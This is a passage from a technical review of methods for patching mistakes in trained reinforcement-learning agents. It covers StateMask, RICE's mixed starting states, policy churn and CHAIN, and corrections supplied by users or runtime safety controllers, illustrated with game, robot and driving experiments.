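Cheng and colleagues ran each experiment three times, with 500 games in each. The standard deviations for StateMask were only 0.12 to 0.20 points in Pong, You-Shall-Not-Pass, Connect 4 and DouDizhu. If the original and patched Pong agents had each played 500 new games in each repeat, chance alone would have made the measured gain vary by nearly two points. The Pong figures instead correspond to 9, 9 and 10 extra wins in the three repeats, and the DouDizhu figures to 2, 2 and 3.

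The small variation in Pong suggests that the original and patched agents played the same 500 games, and that the three repeats probably used much the same games too, perhaps with a fixed list of starting positions. Sharing games between the two agents would not explain it alone. If the patch saved nine games in 500 on average and lost none, the number saved would still vary by about three between fresh sets of games, which is five times the variation in Pong.

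Reusing the same games is a good way to compare patches, because every agent faces the same situations. However, three repeats on the same games are hardly more informative than one, and the small deviations across them don't show how much the gain would vary in new games. A net gain of nine games is unlikely to be due to chance if the patch saved nine and ruined none, but chance could easily explain it if the patch saved 40 and ruined 31.

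### The table patch gains almost nothing

In the supplement to *StateMask*, the researchers also reran the look-up-table patch from *EDGE* on the two robot games, following the original settings. The original gains with steps chosen by EDGE were 2.91 points in You-Shall-Not-Pass and 1.21 in Kick-And-Defend. The rerun gave these results:

| Game | EDGE | Value | Lazy gap | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
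| You-Shall-Not-Pass | +0.00 | +0.75 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Kick-And-Defend | +0.00 | +0.00 | +0.00 | +0.00 |

Cheng and colleagues suggest that a table is a rigid rule whose success depends heavily on the quality of its entries. This plausibly explains why the table did worse than fine-tuning, but not why the same method had gained nearly three points before.

In Kick-And-Defend, the change was zero in all three repeats for all four tables. If the agent had used the tables' actions and they were no better than its own, they would probably have saved or lost at least a few games. It is more likely that the tables were empty or that the agent almost never met a stored state. The matching rule is so strict that a slightly different version of the simulator or a wider range of starting positions could be enough to prevent matches.

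The agents or opponents may also have been different. Both teams downloaded the robots from the same public collection, but it contains several versions, including three kickers. The effects of randomising actions also suggest that the set-up had changed. When Guo and colleagues randomised 30 steps chosen by EDGE, in games of up to 200 steps, the runner's win rate fell by 35.13 points. When Cheng and colleagues randomised 30% of the steps, also chosen by EDGE, it fell by only 11.68 points.

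The original gain in Kick-And-Defend was about one standard error, so it could be due to chance. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the larger gain in You-Shall-Not-Pass. Knowing how many entries each table had and how many times they were used would help settle the question. Without this information, the original gains are weak evidence that such a table can improve an agent.

### Weaker agents gain much more

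Fine-tuning had a much larger effect on weaker agents. Cheng and colleagues used Pong, Connect 4 and Breakthrough agents from halfway through training, and the weakest available kicker for Kick-And-Defend. With StateMask, these agents gained 13.60 points in Pong, 37.60 in Connect 4, 69.00 in Breakthrough and 10.26 in Kick-And-Defend.

The choice of starting states mattered less in some of these cases. In Breakthrough, the gains with the other scores ranged from 65.80 to 68.80 points, nearly as high as with StateMask. A gain of 69 points means the agent started with a win rate of at most 31%, so all four patches probably brought it close to winning every game. In Connect 4, the gains with value and the lazy gap were within two points of the gain with StateMask, but the gain with EDGE was almost 13 points lower.

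An agent from halfway through training would probably improve if its training continued. The experiments don't include an agent that received the same amount of extra training from ordinary starting positions, or from randomly chosen points in its episodes, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from practising in critical states rather than from practising longer. An agent that practises only from critical states may also overfit to them and get worse at the rest of the task.

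## Mixing critical states with ordinary starting states

A year after StateMask, Cheng and colleagues reported in *RICE* that fine-tuning only from critical states can make an agent overfit, because it practises in too narrow a range of situations. Their method, also called RICE, starts some practice episodes in critical states and the rest where episodes normally begin.

### Improvement that doesn't carry over to whole episodes

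Researchers demonstrated the problem with an agent that alters malicious files until a malware detector no longer recognises them, a task used to test detectors. They fine-tuned the agent in several ways and tested each version in 500 runs.

| Practice episodes start from | Test episodes start from | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Ordinary starts | 33.8% |
| Ordinary starts | Ordinary starts | 38.8% |
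| Critical states | Critical states | 50.8% |
| Critical states | Ordinary starts | 36.2% |
| A mixture | Ordinary starts | 58.4% |
| A mixture, with a bonus for exploring | Ordinary starts | 68.2% |

After training only from critical states, the agent succeeded in about half the episodes that began in such a state, but it did hardly better than before in whole episodes. This training also shifted the agent from relying almost entirely on one kind of alteration to relying almost entirely on another. After training from a mixture of critical and ordinary starting states, the agent used both kinds.

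Success may be easier from critical states, so the drop from 50.8% to 36.2% doesn't prove overfitting. The experiment doesn't include the original agent's success rate from those states, which would show whether it is. The comparison in whole episodes is more convincing, because training on the mixture did 22 points better than training on critical states alone, with a standard error of about three points.

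However, each row appears to describe a single fine-tuned agent, and results on this task vary a lot between agents. In the main experiment in *RICE*, practising only from critical states raised the success rate from 42.2% to 50.1%, compared with 49.3% for continued training from ordinary starts. Practising only from critical states therefore risks overfitting, but this doesn't always cancel the benefit.

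### How RICE chooses starting states

RICE begins by training a mask network like StateMask's, but with a simpler objective, which is to maximise the masked agent's return plus a small bonus α for each masked step:

reward for the mask network = ordinary reward + α × (1 if it masks the step, otherwise 0)

This took 16.8% less time on average, and the scores did about as well in the fidelity test.

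Fine-tuning then starts each practice episode in one of two ways. With probability p, the agent plays a fresh episode, the mask network scores every state in it, and the simulator resets to the state with the highest score. Otherwise, the episode starts normally. The resulting distribution of starting states is

μ(s) = β d_critical(s) + (1 − β) ρ(s)

Here μ(s) is the probability that practice starts in state s, d_critical is the distribution of the selected critical states, and ρ is the distribution of ordinary starting states. The share β corresponds to p in the algorithm. Starting from critical states gives the agent extra practice where its choices matter, while ordinary starts keep it practising the whole task, including how to reach the critical states.

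Suppose all the critical resets lead to the fork from the first section, which the agent reaches in 20% of ordinary episodes. With β at 0.25, it practises at the fork in 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 40%, of its episodes. It still reaches the look-alike junction in 22.5% of episodes, down from 30% in ordinary training. With β at 1, it never reaches the junction, so training can't correct it if it starts turning right at the junction too.

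*Exploring Restart Distributions* (2018) had already combined an environment's own starting states with states from the agent's memory, at a fixed ratio. RICE adds the selection of states by importance score.

Starting at the fork is not enough if the agent keeps turning left. RICE therefore rewards it for reaching unfamiliar states, using a technique called random network distillation. One network, f, has random weights that never change, and a second network, f̂, learns to predict its output. The prediction is poor in states the agent has rarely visited, so the error serves as a measure of novelty:

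bonus = λ × (f(s′) − f̂(s′))²

The bonus for a state s′ shrinks as the agent returns to it. RICE adds the bonus to the task reward and updates the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy.

### A guarantee with demanding assumptions

Cheng and colleagues use an earlier result by Kakade and Langford to limit how far the fine-tuned agent can fall short of the best possible policy:

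J(best) − J(fine-tuned) ≤ ε/(1 − γ)² × max over s of [ d_best(s) / μ(s) ]

In this formula, d_best(s) is the discounted share of time that the best policy spends in state s. The largest available advantage, averaged over the states that the fine-tuned agent visits during practice, must be below ε. The ratio is large if the best policy often visits a state where practice episodes rarely start. Mistakes in that state barely affect ε, but they can greatly reduce the return in real episodes.

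The researchers claim that critical states give a smaller ratio, and therefore a tighter limit, than states chosen randomly from the agent's episodes. One assumption is that in every state, a random action is no better on average than the policy's own. If so, the masked agent can't do better than the original, so maximising its return is a safe way to bring that return closer to the original's.

This assumption is false at the fork, because a random choice succeeds more often than the agent's own. The mask network in RICE will therefore give the fork a low score. Cheng and colleagues had already found this fault in this objective when they developed StateMask. RICE can still find less extreme mistakes. For example, if three actions succeed 90%, 50% and 0% of the time, an agent that takes the second does slightly better than random but could gain 40 percentage points by taking the first.

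The other main assumption is that the policy already visits the states that the best policy would visit. The claim also requires that a better policy always cover those states at least as well as a worse one. The researchers checked this only in a two-state environment. They also treat a high importance score as a sign of a high action value, but action values can be high even in states where the choice of action hardly matters.

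Even if all the assumptions hold, the limit is very loose. With γ at 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000, so for a success rate the formula guarantees nothing unless ε is below 0.0001. The limit also doesn't explain why mixing helps, because the researchers drop the ordinary starts from μ in the last step of the proof. That leaves an expression that is smallest when β is 1, a setting that did badly in their experiments.

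### Blind spots

Many mistakes violate the assumption about visited states. The agent that always turns left at the fork never reaches the narrow road on the right, which the best policy uses. The ratio of the best policy's visits to that road to the agent's is infinite, so the guarantee no longer applies. If the agent turned right once in every hundred visits to the fork, the ratio would be about 100.

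RICE may still repair this mistake if the fork scores high enough, because the novelty bonus encourages the agent to try the road. It helps much less when the agent never gets near the place where it should act differently. Cheng and colleagues illustrated this with Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. After a million training steps, their agent was still stuck near the start, so RICE could only choose from states there, and it helped no more than the novelty bonus alone.

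Resets to other states can help where RICE does not. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use simulators, describes an experiment in another version of Mountain Car. The agent started from random states for the first two million steps and from ordinary states after that. It learned a better policy than an agent trained without resets, even when both were tested without them. Random resets can include states the agent has never reached, whereas RICE uses only states from the agent's own episodes.

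Episodes from an existing good policy are another source of starting states. In a simulated task of arranging objects on a table, *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that starting the agent from states visited by an optimal policy sped up learning and raised performance by nearly 18%. A developer with a faulty agent usually has no such policy, but a few expert demonstrations may be enough to supply these states.

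### Results on eight tasks

Cheng and colleagues tested RICE on four robot tasks in MuJoCo and four applications. The robots are a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a running cheetah and an arm that reaches for a target. The applications are defending a computer network, driving a car through traffic, altering malware and mining cryptocurrency. In the mining task, a miner decides when to withhold newly mined blocks to earn more than its normal share.

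Cheng and colleagues compared RICE with jump-start reinforcement learning (JSRL), from *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022), among other methods. In JSRL, a guide policy plays the first part of each practice episode and a learning policy plays the rest. The handover happens late in the episode at first and moves towards the beginning as results improve. Cheng and colleagues used copies of the agent being patched for both policies. *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the handover in effect changes the distribution of starting states. JSRL is therefore similar to RICE, but it doesn't need a simulator that can jump to a chosen state, and it sets the handover point by schedule rather than by the state's importance.

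The table shows average rewards, except for malware, where it shows success rates in percent. Higher is better for both. "Random states" is RICE with states chosen at random from the agent's episodes instead of critical ones.

| Task | Before | Continued training | JSRL | Critical states only | Random states | RICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,635 | 3,652 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
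| Walker | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,964 | 3,967 | 3,970 | 3,983 |
| Reaching arm | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.23 | −3.45 | −3.11 | −2.66 |
| Cheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,128 | 2,085 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.36 | 14.93 | 14.88 | 14.53 | 15.09 | 16.56 |
| Network defence | −23.64 | −23.58 | −22.97 | −26.98 | −25.94 | −20.02 |
| Driving | 10.30 | 13.37 | 11.26 | 7.62 | 11.72 | 17.03 |
| Malware | 42.20 | 49.33 | 43.10 | 50.13 | 48.60 | 57.53 |

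RICE had the highest average in every task. In the robot tasks, continued training from ordinary starts achieved between 76% and 95% of RICE's improvement, so mixing in critical states added little. In the applications, continued training from ordinary starts achieved at most 47%. Training only from critical states made the agent worse than before in network defence and driving.

RICE also has the novelty bonus, so mixing can't account for all of its lead over methods without one. The comparison with random states is fairer because it changes only how RICE selects the states. In driving, RICE scored 17.03 with critical states and 11.72 with random ones, with standard deviations below two. In the malware task, the difference was nine points but the standard deviations were about eight, so the evidence is much weaker.

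The researchers varied p, the probability that an episode starts in a critical state. Results were poor at 0 and 1, and generally best at 0.25 or 0.5. Any positive novelty bonus helped, and its exact size mattered less. The researchers chose p and the bonus size separately for each task, which may have given RICE a slight advantage over methods with fewer settings to adjust.

In one driving episode, the agent crossed two lanes and hit another car. The mask network gave its highest score to the lane change, which happened early enough that a different action could still have prevented the crash. After fine-tuning, the agent took a different path and reached its destination.

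In the malware task, correcting the reward function helped more than changing the starting states. The agent repeated an action and received similar rewards each time, but the mask network scored only the first use as important. This mismatch led the researchers to find flaws in the reward function. A new agent trained with a corrected reward succeeded 72.0% of the time, compared with 57.5% for RICE.

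### Practising where the agent fails

RICE resets to the highest-scoring state of an episode even if the agent already acts correctly there. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this wastes practice and suggest filtering out such states. Developers of humanoid robot controllers have since used the agent's own failures as a more direct signal. Their controllers learn in simulation to imitate recorded human movements, and each practice episode can start at any point in a recording. These agents are still in training, but their developers must also choose where practice starts.

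*BeyondMimic* (2025) divides each recording into one-second segments and starts more episodes in segments where the robot often fails. It mixes this distribution with a uniform one to keep the robot practicing the easier segments and to limit catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills while learning new ones. The mixture has the same form as RICE's, but uses failure rates in place of importance scores.

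*X-WBC* (2026) reserves 10% of the starts for uniform sampling and limits how much a high failure rate can raise a segment's share. It also drops segments where the robot fails at least 98% of the time, most of which contain movements that are physically impossible for it. Dropping these segments leaves more practice for the others, but could also remove a movement the robot could learn with more help.

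Measuring failure rates is slow when there are many segments. The training library in *Trust What Repeats* (2026) has 746,000, and visiting each one once would take about 25,000 training iterations. The method instead uses a world model, a learned approximation of the simulator, to predict how well the robot will do from each segment. Half the episodes start in a random segment, 40% in the segments with the worst 5% of predictions, and 10% in segments that earlier rankings placed in that group. On recordings outside the training set, the predictions ranked a failed recording as harder than a successful one over 90% of the time, compared with about 75% for the value function alone.

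*BlinkMimic* (Chen, 2026) tested whether extra practice removes a specific failure. Most of a simulated robot's late failures came from one of its 40 recordings, at a floor roll followed by standing up. A policy trained on that recording alone soon stopped failing, so the movement was learnable. In training on all 40, only about 1% of episodes started in the ten seconds before the difficult spot. When Chen raised this share to 10%, the robot failed in none of 256 test runs spread over six checkpoints. Without the change, it failed 19%, 3.9% and 2.3% of the time at the last three of those checkpoints. The result comes from a single training run, and the failure was already becoming rarer without the change.

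Failures during training can also be a poor guide to where the policy will fail in use, because training adds noise to the robot's actions and varies its physical properties. Chen therefore tested the policy regularly under the conditions of actual use, and drew 15% of the starting states from the failures in those tests and the seconds before them. In an earlier version of the training procedure, this cut late failures from 55 to 14 across three runs. In the final version, late failures fell from 18 to 9, but the runs varied too much to establish an effect.

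### Keeping the whole task in practice

The mask network in RICE is trained on the original agent, so its scores may become outdated as fine-tuning changes the policy. *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* (Mehra, Capone and Schneider, 2025) found evidence of this problem in a maze where agents had to cross a narrow bridge between lava pits. Training episodes started from states in a few expert demonstrations, with more weight on states where episodes tended to end early. The researchers compared a version that kept updating the weights with one that fixed them based on how dangerous each state was for an agent acting at random.

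With fixed weights, the agent learned faster at first but later became less successful from unfamiliar starting positions. Updating the weights prevented this decline and also worked better than JSRL or starting uniformly from the demonstrated states. All these agents learned from scratch in one maze. An already trained agent probably changes less during fine-tuning, so outdated scores may do less damage.

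Practising a critical decision can also improve that decision without improving performance on the whole task. In *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in DoorKey, a grid world where the agent must collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They continued training the same saved agents under different conditions, with equal practice in each. One condition mixed ordinary starts with starts from later stages of the task, such as just after the agent had picked up the key. The mixture improved success from ordinary starts in 11 of 12 comparisons.

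In another condition, they varied the situation only at decisions about the door. The agent's decisions there improved in all 12 comparisons, but its success from ordinary starts improved in only seven, close to what chance would produce. As Shi and colleagues point out, the agent also has to reach the door before it can open it.

Extra starting states may be needed only temporarily. Shi and colleagues built a four-stage task in which agents with limited capacity practised from all four stages for a time, then returned to ordinary starts. In all 20 pairs, these agents ended with higher returns than agents that had always started at the first stage. *DiPLO* (2026), which trains a humanoid to move objects, also uses adaptive starting points for the first 25,000 iterations and uniform ones afterwards.

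Mixing makes forgetting less likely but doesn't rule it out. In one of Chen's runs, the robot completed all 40 recordings at three checkpoints in a row. Much later in the run, it failed one of them in all four test attempts, even though practice had continued on the full set. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that large batches of experience help prevent forgetting when many starting states lead to failure.

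## How one weight update changes actions in other states

A neural network uses the same weights in every state, so fine-tuning it at a critical state probably changes its output in most other states too. Training the agent from its ordinary starting states gives later updates a chance to correct any harm, but every update still affects states outside its training data.

### A correction that flips a second choice

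Even a small linear model has this problem. Suppose an agent estimates action values from two features of the state, x₁ and x₂, and takes the action with the higher estimate. Each action has its own two weights:

Q(s,a) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The features are (1, 0) at the fork and (0.1, 1) at a crossroads elsewhere. The weights are (0.3, 0.67) for left and (0.2, 0.63) for right, so the agent goes left in both places. All its estimates are correct except the one for going right at the fork, which should be 0.8. A training step on the fork corrects that estimate by raising the first weight for right from 0.2 to 0.8.

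| State | Left | Right, before the update | Right, after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Crossroads | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

The agent now correctly goes right at the fork, but it also goes right at the crossroads, where this lowers its chance of success by 0.05. The crossroads has little in common with the fork, and the choice there flips only because the two actions were nearly tied. At the look-alike junction, where left is worth 0.9 and right 0.5, the same update would flip the choice only if the junction's first feature were above two thirds. A value that high is plausible because the junction looks much like the fork, and the mistake would lower the agent's chance of success by 0.4.

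The model can represent both states correctly. Lowering the second weight for right to 0.57 restores the estimate of 0.65 at the crossroads without affecting the fork. The training step didn't do this because it used data only from the fork.

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, give a similar approximation for neural networks. If an update corrects an error δ in one estimate, another estimate changes by about

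α × k × δ

α is the step size, and k measures how much the two estimates depend on the same weights. In the example, α is 1, k is 0.1 and δ is 0.6, so the estimate at the crossroads rises by 0.06. In a deep network, the value estimates for different actions also share most of their weights, so correcting one can shift the others.

### Nearly one state in ten after a single update

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often such flips happen in DoubleDQN and R2D2, two agents that learn to play Atari games. Both estimate the value of each action and usually take the highest-valued one. The researchers compared each network with a copy from one update earlier on states from the agent's recorded experience, and counted how often the preferred action had changed. They call this rapid change policy churn.

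Across 15 games, the preferred action changed in about 9% of states per update for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2. A DoubleDQN update uses only 32 recorded steps, from a memory that holds a million. More than 50 practitioners estimated how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of states, and their median answer was 1,000.

In R2D2, the share of states where the preferred action differed from the original policy's rose quickly over successive updates and then levelled off, generally between 20% and 60%. After 100 updates, the policy usually differed from the original little more than it had after 20. This is consistent with the preferred action changing repeatedly in the same states while staying stable in others.

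Churn also continued late in training on Pong, where each update still changed about 5% of preferred actions even though the score stayed flat.

### Shared weights and noisy updates

To find the cause of churn, Schaul and colleagues trained DoubleDQN normally for 50 million frames and then changed parts of the procedure. In one test, the network learned only from games played by a frozen copy of itself. In another, it also learned to predict the returns in those games, which removed the moving targets of ordinary training. Churn remained high in both tests.

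Freezing every layer except the last sharply reduced churn. Training could then no longer change the features, so the network was a linear model like the one in the example. Updating such a model can still change the chosen action in other states.

Small differences in estimated value between actions contributed to churn, and a training method that widens the gap between the best action and the rest reduced it substantially. Duplicate actions were not the main cause. Giving the agent the full set of Atari actions in every game, which makes some of them redundant, barely affected churn, and most flips were between actions with different effects.

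The researchers conclude that churn on this scale probably requires both a deep network and noisy updates, for example from small batches or high learning rates. For comparison, they trained a network to recognise handwritten digits. Its answer for an average image changed about ten times over 1,000 to 10,000 updates, so each update changed the answers for about 0.1% to 1% of images. A deep network therefore doesn't necessarily churn as much as the Atari agents did.

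The patches in *StateMask* and *RICE* fine-tune a policy network, whereas DoubleDQN and R2D2 choose actions from estimated values. In a preliminary experiment, Schaul and colleagues found comparable churn in an agent with a policy network, and this churn fell to zero as they reduced the learning rate to zero.

### How errors in values and actions reinforce each other

Many agents have both a policy network and a value network, or critic, which estimates the value of the policy's actions. Tang and Berseth define value churn as a change in the critic's estimates for states outside the training batch, and policy churn as a change in the policy's output for those states.

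Value churn and policy churn can each cause more of the other, which Tang and Berseth call the chain effect. Value churn can make a poor action look good, so that the next update trains the policy to take it. Policy churn changes the actions that the agent will take later, and this changes the training targets of the many critics that learn from the estimated values of those actions.

In *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026), an agent trained with PPO had to cross a small grid world where the best route led through the bottom room. After about 50 rounds of training, the critic overestimated the value of states along the left wall, which the researchers attribute to value churn. Ten rounds later, the agent had learned to avoid the bottom room, and it ended up with a worse route. A variant that evaluated each policy for longer before changing it overestimated these values less and found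 the best route.

Tang and Berseth point out that PPO's limit on policy changes applies only to states in the current batch. In other states, the policy can change by more than the limit without the algorithm detecting it.

### Penalising changes outside the batch

Tang and Berseth's remedy, CHAIN, draws a second batch of states at each update and penalises changes in the network's output there. For action values, the training objective becomes

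ordinary loss + λ × average of (Q_now − Q_previous)² over the second batch

Q_previous is the estimate from before the last update, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. CHAIN penalizes the change from the last update. Ideally, it would penalize the change the next update is about to cause, but the new weights don't exist yet.

In MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, DoubleDQN's preferred action changed in over 20% of states within 20 updates. CHAIN reduced this churn considerably and improved scores. With PPO on simulated robots, CHAIN improved returns in two of four tasks and made little difference in the other two. The gains were larger in bigger networks. When Tang and Berseth made PPO's networks four times wider, CHAIN raised the average return from 3,014 to 4,917 for a four-legged robot and from 2,998 to 4,831 for a humanoid.

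They argue that lowering the learning rate is not a substitute, but their evidence is mixed. Halving it reduced the four-legged robot's return from 3,069 to 2,409 under another algorithm, TD3, but improved DoubleDQN's scores in both games they tested. These agents were learning from scratch, where a low learning rate can leave too little time to learn the task. A patch starts from a trained network, so a low rate may be more suitable.

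Developers could adapt CHAIN for patching by filling the second batch with states where they want to preserve the agent's behaviour. The penalty would also have to compare the network with the original agent, because CHAIN compares it with the previous update, which could let many small changes add up to a large one.

An update can also improve actions in states outside the batch. In experiments with TD3 and a similar algorithm, Tang and Berseth found that policy churn generally moved the agents towards actions that their critics rated higher. If those ratings were right, the churn improved the agents' behaviour. Similarly, a patch at one fork might correct the same mistake at similar forks.

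### What a single update does to the return

The share of changed actions doesn't show how much an update affects performance. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) found in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* that a single update to a simulated robot's policy can lead to a wide range of returns. Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) measured this variation in *Moments Matter* by updating a policy many times, each time from the same weights but with a different batch of data. The table shows the standard deviation of the resulting returns, averaged over ten training runs. It also includes a modified algorithm that penalises states where the critic predicts unusually extreme returns.

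| Robot | PPO | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 196 |

The penalty reduced the spread by 75% in Walker2D but increased it in HalfCheetah. Some of the spread may come from chance, since even an unchanged policy gets different returns from one test episode to the next. Jabs and colleagues don't report that variation separately, so it is unclear how much the updates contributed.

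*Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) found large jumps in reward between consecutive updates of agents trained by imitation, even though their training loss changed smoothly. A patch could therefore match the desired actions more and more closely in its training states while the agent gets worse at the whole task.

How much weight change a policy can tolerate also depends on how it was trained. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) added random changes to the weights of agents that had solved a task, and measured how large the changes had to be for half the altered copies to fail. Agents trained with evolution strategies, which improve a network by trying random variations of its weights, tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO agents did, depending on the definition of failure.

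Long training may make churn worse. In *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found that when agents learn in changing conditions, churn increases as the network loses plasticity, its ability to adapt to something new. A patch may therefore have more side effects if the finished agent's network has lost plasticity.

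### What this means for a finished agent

None of these studies was designed to repair particular mistakes in a finished agent, and a high rate of churn doesn't necessarily make a patch harmful. By the performance difference identity, the harm from a flip depends on how much worse the new action is and how often the patched agent reaches that state. Suppose a patch changes 20 actions in a 200-step game, and each change lowers the chance of winning by 0.001. Together they lower it by two percentage points, about as much as the stronger agents gained from retraining with StateMask. A single flip at the look-alike junction, which the agent reaches in 30% of episodes, lowers it by twelve percentage points.

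There is some evidence that harmful flips are rarer than harmless ones. In Catch, a simple game where the agent moves a paddle under a falling ball, Schaul and colleagues could calculate which choices mattered. Late in training, churn was concentrated in states where the choice made no difference, and important actions changed less and less often. But the agent was still practising the whole game, so it could correct important mistakes as they appeared. An agent that practises only from a few critical states loses much of this protection.

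Training on fixed recordings of good play may not correct a patched agent's errors. Schaul and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which researchers copied a strong agent and continued training the copy on games played by the original. The copy became unstable and sometimes collapsed, even though the recordings showed good play. Because it never acted on its new errors, the data contained nothing to correct them. This is a reason to let a patched agent practise in a simulator with its current policy.

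To measure how a patch affects performance in other states, developers could record the agent's preferred actions in a large set of ordinary states before and after fine-tuning. For each state where the action changed, they could reset the simulator to that state, try the old and new actions, and let the original policy finish each episode. The difference in average return is the advantage lost or gained. They would need to weight this difference by how often the patched agent visits the state, so the set should include states from the patched agent's episodes.

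This method detects large losses easily but needs many more runs to detect small ones. With success rates near 50%, 50 runs of each action give a standard error of ten percentage points for the difference, which is small enough to detect a loss of 40 points. Reducing the standard error to two points takes 1,250 runs of each action for every state tested. The combined effect of many small losses is easier to measure by running both agents through whole episodes from the same starting positions.

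Developers would also need to repeat the fine-tuning with different random batches, since a single result may be unusually good or bad. They could then compare these agents with a second set, given the same number of updates from ordinary starts only, to separate the damage caused by concentrating on critical states from the damage caused by any further training.

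## Corrections supplied by a person or a safety controller

The patching methods described so far require finding a better action, through random trials or practice. Sometimes a better action is already available, because a person watching a game may know what the agent should have done, or because a cautious backup controller can often keep a car on the road even if the controller drives badly. Developers still have to decide where else the correction should apply. They can keep it as an override, which leaves the error in the network, or train the agent to act correctly by itself, which can change its behaviour elsewhere.

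### Patches described in a sentence

*Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) lets people with no expertise in reinforcement learning correct an agent that plays a clone of Super Mario Bros. The agent represents each state as a short list of features, such as the terrain in a three-by-three grid, the distance to the nearest enemy and whether a cliff is nearby.

A user pauses the game, scrolls back to the moment the mistake began and asks why the agent didn't take a different action. In response, the program shows a template sentence containing the agent's action, its current subgoal and two features of the state. These are the features that occur most often in states of similar value where the agent takes the same action. The user then edits the sentence with drop-down menus, for example changing "run right to make progress" to "jump right to kill an enemy".

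The program turns the edited sentence into a patch by building a small practice area that fits the chosen features. For the first few steps, the agent always takes the suggested action. After that it mostly follows its old policy but acts at random 20% of the time, and this share rises by five percentage points with each failure. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the user's subgoal. Practice normally stops after three successes, and the program then computes a local policy from the agent's experience. It copies this policy into the main one in every state that has the chosen feature values. The process takes 5 to 30 seconds.

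The agent therefore starts from the suggested action and can learn the rest of the manoeuvre. This matters when a correction works only if later actions change too.

### The chosen features set the scope

The features have about 62 million possible combinations of values, although many can't occur in the game. Specifying the horizontal and vertical distance to the enemy, with seven possible values each, leaves about 1.3 million. Also specifying the terrain in one grid cell leaves a third of those. By comparison, the table in *EDGE* matched only near copies of recorded states.

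A correction with a wide scope can cover many similar encounters, but it will also apply in the wrong situations if its features leave out whatever made the action right. One of the agent's mistakes was to jump at an enemy beneath a low platform, hit the platform and die. In Arzate Cruz and Igarashi's corrected example, one of the two features is the platform overhead, so the patch doesn't apply in the open.

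Two of their other corrections have identical features, with the enemy at the same horizontal and vertical distance. In one, the agent should jump right to kill the enemy, while in the other it should make a fast jump right to get past an enemy trapped beside a pipe. If those two features alone defined both patches, the later patch would replace the earlier one. The researchers acknowledge that contradictory patches can cause unwanted behaviour, and suggest letting users restrict a patch to one place in the level.

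Thirteen students and staff members tested the system. The agent had learned to play on the game's original first level, and the researchers designed a new level to make it fail in three places. Twelve participants got the agent to finish the new level, and fixing the three bugs took 25 minutes on average. Only eight could make every change they wanted, partly because the agent's features couldn't express some changes. The researchers also tried to fix the bugs by training eight new agents with adjusted rewards, which took three to seven hours each. Two of these agents still had all three bugs, and the other six still had one.

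However, participants tested their patches on the level they were correcting, and the study doesn't report whether the patched agents could still finish the original level. Patches this broad could easily cause side effects there.

### Controllers that step in before an accident

A safety controller can supply corrections without anyone watching. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) pairs a vehicle's learned policy with a controller that has a model of how the vehicle moves. At each step, the controller checks whether some sequence of later actions could keep the vehicle safe for a fixed number of steps after the policy's proposed action. If so, the proposed action goes ahead. Otherwise, the controller looks for a safe action and uses that instead.

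The controller looks for a safe action, which isn't necessarily a good one, and frequent switching between the controller and the neural network can make a car weave. The search is also too slow for a real car, although a simulator can pause until it finishes. In the driving experiment, the search took 0.39 seconds on average, compared with 0.0003 seconds for the neural network, and the car needed a new action every 0.03 seconds.

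Zhou and colleagues therefore used the overrides as training data, so that the policy would need fewer of them. The objective is a policy whose actions the safety controller accepts as often as possible. (The formula printed in the preprint would make it accept them as rarely as possible, which appears to be a mistake.)

The simplest version, called naive repair, runs the policy and the controller together and records the actions the vehicle took, including the overrides. The network then learns to imitate these actions. The procedure repeats, adding new runs to the old ones, until the controller no longer intervenes.

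Even a perfect imitation would inherit the controller's poor driving. Zhou and colleagues use the performance difference identity to limit the damage, assuming that the original policy was the best possible one for its task when safety is ignored. If each of the H steps in a run costs between 0 and 1, the overrides add at most

ε₁H + ε₂(H − 1) + ε₃(H − 1)H/2

to the expected cost, where ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are the probabilities that a run contains at least one, two and three overrides. In a 100-step run, a 2% chance of three or more overrides adds 99 to this limit, about as much as the whole run can cost. The formula shows why repeated overrides are a concern, but it is too loose to predict their actual cost.

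The researchers' second method is also designed to stay close to the original policy. Among the policies that need no overrides, it searches for the one whose actions differ least from the original policy's in the states the new policy visits. It starts from the safe runs of a naively repaired policy. Using the model of the vehicle, it adjusts each run to bring its actions closer to those the original policy would take, while keeping every state safe. The network then trains on the adjusted runs. If the network needs overrides again, naive repair removes that need, and the process repeats until the difference stops shrinking.

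### Ice on a roundabout

Zhou and colleagues first tested both repairs in Mountain Car. The original policy reached the hilltop in 83.8 steps on average, but always broke a newly added speed limit on arrival. Naive repair raised the average to 89.3 steps. The repair that stayed close to the original policy averaged 84.9 steps, with no overrides.

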